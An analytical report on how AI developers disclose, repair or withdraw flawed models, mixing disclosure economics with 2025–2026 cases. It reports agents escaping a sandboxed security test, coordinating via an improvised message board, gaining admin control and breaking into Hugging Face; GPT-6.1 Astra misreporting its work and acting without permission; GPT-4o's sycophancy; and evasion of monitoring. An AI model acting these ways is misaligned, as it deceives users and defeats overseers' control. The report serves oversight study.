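| b | What giving a warning is worth to the laboratory, before any costs | 2 |
| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning; costs are spread evenly from 0 to C | 10 |
| q | The chance that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How probable the rival must think it that the laboratory is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.5 |
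| K_L | What a less advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| K_H | What an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates | 3 |

If q is no higher than u, warnings never cause the rival to accelerate. If q is higher, the rival accelerates after a share *x* of warnings:

*x* = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

If b is greater than b†, the rival accelerates after every warning. The share of laboratories that warn is (b − K*x*)/C, where K is K_H if the laboratory is advanced and K_L if it isn't.

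In the example, b† = 3 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = 7, so the rival accelerates after 2/7 (28.6 percent) of warnings. Advanced laboratories with evidence of danger warn 11.4 percent of the time, and the others 17.1 percent.

The rival accelerates after 28.6 percent of warnings because always or never accelerating would be unstable. If it never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, and 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced ones. The rival benefits from accelerating when that share is above 50 percent, so it would start to accelerate. If it always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 and gain 2 by warning, so it would never warn. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. At 28.6 percent, half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival does equally well whether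 or not it accelerates.

Most of the silence in this example would occur even without the rival. Only 20 percent of laboratories would warn in that case, because for the rest the cost of preparing a warning exceeds the benefit of 2. The rival lowers the overall rate to 13.7 percent, mainly because fewer advanced laboratories warn, and theirs are probably the findings outsiders most need to hear.

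Suppose that a government reward, or good publicity, doubles b to 4. Both kinds of laboratory then warn twice as often, and the rival accelerates after 57.1 percent of warnings, twice the previous share. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to acceleration therefore quadruples, from 3.9 to 15.7 percent. Someone who looked only at the published warnings would miss this increase, because half of them would still come from advanced laboratories.

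Such rewards can also undo Ding's guarantee that voluntary warnings make an accident less likely, because that guarantee depends on the laboratory being rewarded only for avoiding the accident. In Ding's own numerical example, which uses different values, warnings raise the risk once b exceeds 4.95. As a remedy, Ding proposes letting laboratories also warn defenders confidentially. With b at 4, this option cuts the rival's chance of accelerating after a public warning from 61 percent to 8 percent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

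The evidence that rivals respond this way is thin. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding's best example comes from mathematics. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case, OpenAI was reacting to news of progress, not to a safety warning.

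### From dangerous capabilities to defects

Most defects suggest weakness, unlike a dangerous capability, which is a sign of strength. A rival that learns of the email leak has no technical lead to chase and is more likely to offer the developer's customers a safer assistant. Ding's formula for acceleration, and the quadrupling that follows from it, therefore do not apply to most defects.

The laboratory's side of the calculation does apply to defects. A developer that finds a defect also weighs what it would gain from disclosure against the effort of preparing a notice and the damage a rival could do with it. It has little reason to count the benefit to everyone else, including competitors, who can check their own models for the same defect without paying for the information. In Ding's model, the laboratories with the most to lose warn least. For defects, those may be the developers with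 the most customers, so the flaws that affect the most people could be among the least likely to be disclosed voluntarily. A popular product also attracts more outsiders who find flaws, which partly offsets this.

Medical devices provide some evidence of how companies respond to news of each other's defects. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some kinds of device and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17 percent, mainly because of what companies learned about competitors' products. This is the opposite of the acceleration in Ding's model. But the regulator released the reports for whole markets at once, so the fall may be a poor guide to what happens when one company voluntarily discloses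 its own defect.

Some AI flaws are also evidence of a model's abilities. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they showed both that OpenAI had failed to control them and that they were good at breaking into computers. A developer that discloses such a flaw may lose cautious customers and spur on its rivals.

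## The case for outside pressure, and how much finders should publish

A developer might keep a flawed model running because exposure seems unlikely, but it has to reconsider once an outsider finds the flaw and could publish it. Advocates of outside pressure rely on that threat. They disagree about how much a finder should publish and when, because attackers can also learn from the details that put pressure on a company.

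### Immediate publication, deadlines and restricted sharing

Supporters of immediate publication, or full disclosure, want users to learn of a flaw as soon as possible so that they can stop using the product or work around the problem. Secrecy leaves users exposed to any attacker who already knows about the flaw. In the 1990s, security researchers tired of waiting for patches began publishing their findings on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. The security writer Bruce Schneier called full disclosure a "damned good idea" in a 2007 essay. He argued that software companies treated vulnerabilities as a public relations problem until researchers published the details, and that private reports get results only because researchers can still threaten to publish. In AI, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator comes closest to this approach, posting working jailbreaks soon after developers release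 a model.

CERT/CC and Google's Project Zero prefer to tell the vendor first and publish after a deadline, which for CERT/CC is normally 45 days. Most users can't protect themselves without a patch, so on this view early publication helps attackers more than users. But a vendor with unlimited time has little reason to hurry. Cattell and colleagues adapted this kind of coordinated disclosure to AI flaws.

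Others would share dangerous details only with people who can act on them, such as the developer's engineers, other affected companies and government defenders. Scott Culp of Microsoft argued in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, that researchers could warn people about a vulnerability without publishing code that exploits it. In AI, Ding's proposal for confidential warnings to defenders and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview follow similar reasoning, although the danger in Anthropic's case was the model's own skill, not a flaw in it.

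### How a deadline changes a vendor's timetable

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyzes when a deadline helps. In its model, a body acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster raises the vendor's costs but reduces users' losses. Because the vendor bears only part of those losses, it typically takes longer than would be best for society as a whole. The public body can speed up the patch by shortening the period of secrecy, because attacks increase after publication and add to the losses the vendor bears.

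A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose producing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor $36 million divided by *t*, so a 60-day patch costs $600,000 and a 120-day patch $300,000. Users lose $10,000 a day while the vulnerability is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of these losses. Everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released, which ends the losses.

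After *t* days, another day's delay saves the vendor 36,000,000/*t*² dollars in development costs. While the vulnerability is secret, that day also costs the vendor $2,500. The two amounts are equal at 120 days, so a vendor under no pressure takes that long. Once the vulnerability is public, each day's delay costs $25,000, and the two amounts are equal at about 38 days.

| When the finder publishes | When the vendor releases a patch | Cost of the patch plus all users' losses |
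|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 38 | $4.74 million |
| Day 30 | Day 38 | $2.04 million |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $1.20 million |
| Only after the patch | Day 120 | $1.50 million |

With a 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes the repair exactly on time, because delay benefits it only while the flaw is secret. A 30-day deadline is worse than none, because the vendor misses it and attackers have eight days to use the published details against users who have no patch. The right deadline therefore depends on how long a repair takes, which an outside finder can only guess.

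Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period of secrecy does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with workarounds instead of a patch, the best period of secrecy is shorter, which supports part of the case for immediate publication. But workarounds can also raise total harm, because earlier publication exposes the users who can't apply them.

### Evidence from software

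Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing a vulnerability makes vendors patch it sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment.

For example, if a vendor has a 1 percent chance each day of patching a secret vulnerability, publication would raise that chance to about 2.5 percent. After 90 days, the vendor would have patched about 60 percent of its secret vulnerabilities and 90 percent of its public ones. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and patched more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the problem. The last result suggests that a lone researcher may get a slower patch from a vendor than a coordination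 center would.

Finders don't choose at random which vulnerabilities to publish, so simple comparisons can mislead. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence on software, plotted data the four researchers released for 2001 to 2003. The plain curves don't support the popular belief that publication speeds up patches. One possible reason is that finders tend to report the worst vulnerabilities privately and vendors fix those first, which would make private reporting look faster than it is. The 2010 estimate is better evidence because it accounts for severity, but it still describes vendors of more than 20 years ago.

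A more recent analysis seems to contradict it. Kenna Security (2020), which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, studied 473 publicly exploited vulnerabilities and concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch is available does not make companies feel more urgency about fixing the problem. But this sample leaves out any vulnerabilities that vendors repaired before attackers could use them, and those are the cases where pressure worked best. Vendors might also respond to a public warning and feel no further urgency when exploit code is added, in which case finders could leave the code out and lose little.

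Google Project Zero may extend its 90-day disclosure deadline if the vendor promises a patch within 14 more days. The deadline falls to seven days when the team finds attackers already using a vulnerability, which makes sense because secrecy can no longer keep it from them. The team doesn't have to threaten vendors case by case, because its first report to each one states that the bug "is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline" (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team still uses this policy. Reports it sent to Apple on October 30, 2026 have a deadline of January 28, 2027, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*.

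Security Magazine quoted Google's team in 2020 as saying that vendors fixed 97.7 percent of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline. The theory predicts this result for a deadline that vendors can meet, but nobody knows how many flaws they would have fixed in that time without the deadline. Vendors may also take a deadline from Google more seriously than one from a graduate student.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

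If a finder stays silent about a flaw, users are safe only until someone who would exploit it finds it too. The developer still won't know about the flaw then, so users will have no fix. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a reason both to report a flaw and to limit how long the developer has to fix it.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each week that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that nobody does over 13 weeks, roughly a 90-day deadline, is 0.99 to the 13th power, or 88 percent. The chance of rediscovery is therefore 12 percent over those 13 weeks and 41 percent over a year.

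Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated the rediscovery rate from 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities in four software projects. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system, but only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Across all four, it was 12.7 percent.

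Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2 percent of the Android ones, so a rediscovery rate of 1 percent a week is a reasonable assumption for that period. It is less reasonable over a whole year, because more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came in the first month. This suggests that some bugs are easy for many people to find and the rest are much harder.

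*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, produced a much lower estimate. It examined more than 200 exploits, obtained from a private source, for vulnerabilities that vendors had not publicly patched. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile. The risk in the first 90 days was below 1 percent, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities it knows about.) Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

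Much of the gap comes from what the two studies measured. RAND's collection resembled the vulnerabilities a sophisticated government might keep for its own operations, while Herr and colleagues used reports to software makers, which cover a wider range of bugs. Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. Criminals rarely report what they find to a vendor, and other finders have little reason to once a patch is out. Even Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that two teams found within days of each other in 2014, does not count as a rediscovery in Herr and colleagues' data, because OpenSSL's records credit only one team. RAND could not count cases where a rival intelligence service found the same vulnerability and kept it secret.

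Rediscovery rates can also be overstated, because some finders submit one bug under several names to collect more than one bounty. An earlier version of Herr and colleagues' paper mistakenly counted some duplicates generated by Google's automated testing system, and correcting the data lowered the rates for both Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. RAND had usable dates for only about 127 of its vulnerabilities. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown said that the average exploit lasts closer to one year than seven.

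The higher estimates are a better guide for an outside finder deciding whether to report a flaw, because they come from the kind of bugs that outsiders find and report. The rate may also have risen since 2017, because many people now search for flaws with the same few AI models and will probably find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues point out that when a testing tool is widely available, malicious people are more likely to be using it too.

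### How far this applies to AI models

Two people who report the same software bug can usually point to the same lines of code, but two people who jailbreak a model may use different words to exploit one weakness. An analyst could count their reports as one flaw or two, and a rediscovery rate for models would depend heavily on that choice, so the software figures are at best a rough guide. Some model flaws are surely easier to rediscover than a browser bug, because anyone who can hold a conversation can stumble on a simple jailbreak, and a popular chatbot has millions of users. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs, gave Herr and colleagues figures that are consistent with easier bugs being rediscovered more often. Finders rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe bugs and 28.1 percent of those one level down, which are presumably easier to find.

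The chance of rediscovery also rises when a flaw affects several developers' models. Suppose five companies' models share a flaw, and a separate group of people studying each model has a 1 percent chance of finding it each week. The chance that at least one group finds it within 13 weeks is 48 percent, compared with 12 percent if only one model had the flaw. This makes it much riskier for a finder to stay silent, but deadlines are also harder to manage. If each company has a 90 percent chance of finishing its repair in 90 days, and they work independently, the chance that all five finish is only 59 percent. A finder who publishes on schedule will often expose the slowest company's customers, but waiting for that company lets it determine the timing for all five.

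A more serious difficulty is that the case for deadlines assumes the patch ends the harm, and some flaws can't be completely repaired. Suppose that in the example above, the developer could block only 80 percent of attacks. Before publication, users were losing $10,000 a day. After publication and repair, they would lose 20 percent of $100,000, or $20,000 a day, indefinitely. Publishing the method would have doubled the daily harm, even if it had made the developer work faster. For such a flaw, the finder has good reason to withhold the method even after the deadline.

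The 30 extra days that Project Zero allows after a patch make little sense for a hosted model, because the developer's repair reaches everyone at once. With open-weight models, a repair can take longer to reach users than it does in ordinary software. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix ready but other companies that build on its software have yet to pass it on to their users. A business that has adapted an open-weight model for its own product is in the same position as those other companies, and it may have to repeat the adaptation and its tests on the repaired version before its customers benefit.

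Finders should also consider whether the people they warn can protect themselves. Someone who learns that her assistant may forward private email can disconnect it from her account that day, so finders have a strong reason to tell her immediately, without describing the hidden instructions that cause the leak. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon mostly endangers people who don't use the model and can't protect themselves by changing a setting. In that case, sharing the details only with the developer and defenders is most sensible, provided they use them.

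Developers may not act on flaws reported through restricted sharing, since it gives up much of the pressure that made outside finders useful. A finder can keep some of that pressure by setting a date for announcing that the flaw exists, which models it affects and whether the developer has repaired it, while withholding the method. Project Zero's early notices, which don't describe the bug, work in a similar way. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, has "mixed feelings" about them. Such a notice lets customers question the vendor early, but they can't tell from it how serious the flaw is. It could also show attackers where to look, which may be enough for them to find a jailbreak, since anyone can search for one by typing prompts.

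## Whether developers repair or withdraw models they know are flawed

A finder who sets a deadline can push a developer to decide, but the developer still chooses whether to repair the model, withdraw it or leave it running. If developers' own interests are enough to make them act, they should deal with serious flaws quickly, before anyone exposes them. If competition leads them to delay, they should make cheap repairs and put off expensive ones, particularly where the people harmed have little power over the company. Cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of these predictions, but they aren't a representative sample because outsiders rarely hear about flaws that a developer repaired quietly or is still hiding.

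### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

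OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran an A/B test, giving the finalists to a small share of users and comparing the reactions. Users preferred a version that employees called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article.

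The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. OpenAI therefore released the model despite a flaw its staff had identified, if the employees are right, or despite a vague warning, by its own account. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

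OpenAI relied on the A/B test results and began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. Users complained as soon as they received it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the answer that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

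OpenAI traced the flaw to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a company rates a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. The update had added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main rating, which had limited sycophancy. It called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let behavior problems block future launches, even when it can't measure them precisely and user tests look good.

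The rollback shows how fast the developer of a hosted model can act. But OpenAI acted only after users complained publicly, and it had released the model despite its own testers' doubts. The repair was also easy, since the previous version was ready and customers wanted it back.

The rollback was also incomplete, because the restored version, GG, which dated from late March, was itself sycophantic. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. OpenAI kept GG anyway, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. As the skeptics would predict, it made the repair that sacrificed little within days and postponed the one that would have sacrificed more.

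### Retiring GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how many crises a less sycophantic model would have prevented. The Human Line Project, a victims' group, has collected 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots. Most involve GPT-4o, but it was the default model of the most popular chatbot, so many cases would be expected even if it were no worse than other models.

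When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it tried to remove GPT-4o. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October, Altman said that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

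That same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He wrote to all employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

Many users liked being flattered, and some depended on it. They pressed OpenAI to keep the flawed model in service. The A/B test had already measured the same preference in April. This counts against the argument that customers make developers repair flaws. In his version of that argument, Zuckerberg assumes that people don't want a model that fails to do what they ask.

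On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal a further reason. They said OpenAI officials had stated in internal meetings that the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

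More than 20,000 people signed petitions against OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt, called the retirement "evil". The founder of the Human Line Project called it overdue, and lawyers suing OpenAI credited their lawsuits for it. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had waited until the removal would affect about one in a thousand ChatGPT users, although that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

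Programmers can keep using two versions of GPT-4o in their own software until January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI's retirement schedule. Both versions date from 2024, before the updates that Altman criticized, so their continued availability is weak evidence that OpenAI knowingly kept selling a model with this flaw.

### Grok's image editing

The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives the skeptics a stronger case. In the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that the company ignored internal warnings and embraced sexual material while trying to make its chatbot, Grok, more popular. According to heise online's summary of the investigation, *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*, safety teams at the social network X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images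 of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people. A CNN report carried by the local station KEYT cited a source who said that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok. These accounts come largely from unnamed insiders.

In late December 2025, xAI added a button to Grok that let people on X edit images, and users began asking it to undress real people in photographs. Between December 29 and January 9, Grok generated and publicly shared about 3 million sexualized images of people who had not consented, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

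xAI's first replies conflicted. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reports that the company answered reporters' requests for comment with "Legacy Media Lies". But Grok's account on X posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to TRT World's *Grok under fire after safeguards fail to block sexualised images of minors* (2026). A chatbot can generate such a post by itself, so it is hard to tell whether anyone at xAI endorsed it.

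On January 9 the company limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, but anyone could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On January 14 it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X, even for subscribers, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (company statement quoted by DW).

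The 3 million images average 250,000 a day. If they were produced at an even rate, switching off image editing on January 3, when news outlets were already reporting the post about lapses, would have prevented about 1.5 million of them. Removing a button is one of the cheapest repairs, so expense doesn't explain the delay. The more likely reason is that the feature attracted users, while most of the harm fell on the people in the photographs, who couldn't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.

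IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June 2026 that sexualized images were still appearing. In response to the outcry over the January images and a class action in March, xAI maintained that it had new safeguards to block explicit deepfakes made without consent. The European Commission has been investigating, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the case as a test of whether regulators can enforce existing rules.

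### Stopped releases and paused training

Stopping a release is usually easier for a developer than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on an unreleased model. OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another in 2026.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, the model it delayed, had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A dangerous ability is not itself a flaw, but OpenAI had to make sure that criminals couldn't use it and that the model wouldn't use it without authorization. The company strengthened its safeguards and released Astra to a limited group of organizations on September 3.

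Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) for the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Reuters also reported the cancellation in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), published by CNA.

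This is the best evidence in the record for trusting developers' own interests. OpenAI's researchers found the flaw before any customer could complain, and the company gave up a product that was better at things customers pay for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had also promised to let bad behavior block a launch, and it kept that promise. The sacrifice was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI was selling a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Sol, by October 8. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

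OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside systems during security tests. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. It did not restart one large run until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

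Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with some security tests of unreleased models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Most of the training had resumed by the time Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described these measures.

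Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have paused without the other. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that competition doesn't rule out restraint, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to reassure investors.

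According to more than two dozen sources interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security reasons.

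Mills's sources can't show how common these doubts are. But if the sources are right about the models, stopping a release removes only part of the danger, because the company can still use the model internally. Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

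### How long developers took

| Case | Already in public use? | When the developer knew | What it did | How long it took | Did public exposure come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Yes | Testers had doubts before April 24 | Restored the previous version | About four days after full release | Yes |
| GPT-4o, remaining sycophancy | Yes | By about the end of April 2025 | Changed the default model, then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Over three months for the default, over nine for removal | Yes |
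| Grok's image editing | Yes | Before launch, according to insiders | Limited it to subscribers on X, then blocked some edits and images | 12 and 17 days after a widely reported image of December 28 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | By August 7, 2026 | Delayed release and added safeguards | About four weeks | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | By September 28, 2026 | Cancelled the release | Before the planned launch | No |
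| OpenAI's training | No | After the break-in at Hugging Face | Paused certain training | Two weeks, longer for some runs | Unclear |
| Anthropic's training | No | By July 2026 | Paused riskier training and some tests | Several weeks | Partly, since OpenAI's break-in was already known |

OpenAI stopped both releases without waiting for the flaws to be exposed, but developers acted on products already in use only after the public complained. This contrast is partly due to outsiders not seeing every repair. OpenAI or xAI could have corrected many other flaws in hosted models without anyone noticing, so the table probably makes developers look slower to act than they are. The table also leaves out flaws that developers know about and haven't acted on, which makes them look more responsive than they are.

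The power to withdraw a hosted model still looks like an advantage, though developers have used it less than they could. Once OpenAI decided to reverse the April update, nearly everyone had the old version back within about a day. The long delays came before such decisions. No developer in these cases took a popular model offline while repairing it. OpenAI normally promises programmers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons, so its terms do not prevent a quick withdrawal.

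### Whether a repair lasts

A developer can act promptly and still fail to fix much. Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A company that trains a model on the conversations where it failed may therefore repair little beyond those conversations, even if the model then passes a test made of similar ones.

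After a security evaluation led to a break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from the evaluation's hardest tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs with its usual safeguards off, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra far more likely to stay within its authorized scope and called it "our most aligned model to date".

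Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had become worse at staying within scope. The repair may well have held in GPT-6 Astra, but it did not fully carry over to the next version. Besides training, OpenAI runs separate monitoring programs that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorized, though they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

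### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety checks before release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years so it could run more safety tests. Altman explained in a post quoted by Samaa TV that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company released the model that August.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2, then took it down almost immediately and explained on X that it had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the files, and copies soon reappeared online under other accounts. Microsoft acted about as fast as OpenAI did with GPT-4o a year later, but it could not withdraw the copies.

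Google's handling of its open-weight model Gemma shows that a model can remain available after its developer withdraws it from a service. In the fall of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, and said it had never intended Gemma for consumers. Programmers could still get the model, and copies people had already downloaded still worked.

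By contrast, OpenAI had nearly complete control over GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some devoted users began building their own versions before OpenAI withdrew it. They could only imitate the model, because OpenAI had never released its parameters.

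## Whether developers tell outsiders what they find

A developer that repairs or withdraws a model can still keep the reason to itself. Three intervals help show how open it has been: the time it took to notice what its model had done, then to tell the people affected, and to tell the public. Slow detection is a sign of poor monitoring, while delay after detection suggests the company was reluctant to talk.

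### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each AI agent had to break into a particular program. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck began sharing tips on an improvised message board, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that might help them pass. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

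Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and told the public on July 21.

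By this account, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognize its own agents. It then told the victim in less than a day and the public in about a day. But by then it had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face was already investigating and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory, which supplies agents with software packages, as a message board, and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed security tests on July 7, four days before the break-in. The people leading that response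 did not know the message board existed.

OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not been running such monitors on these tests.

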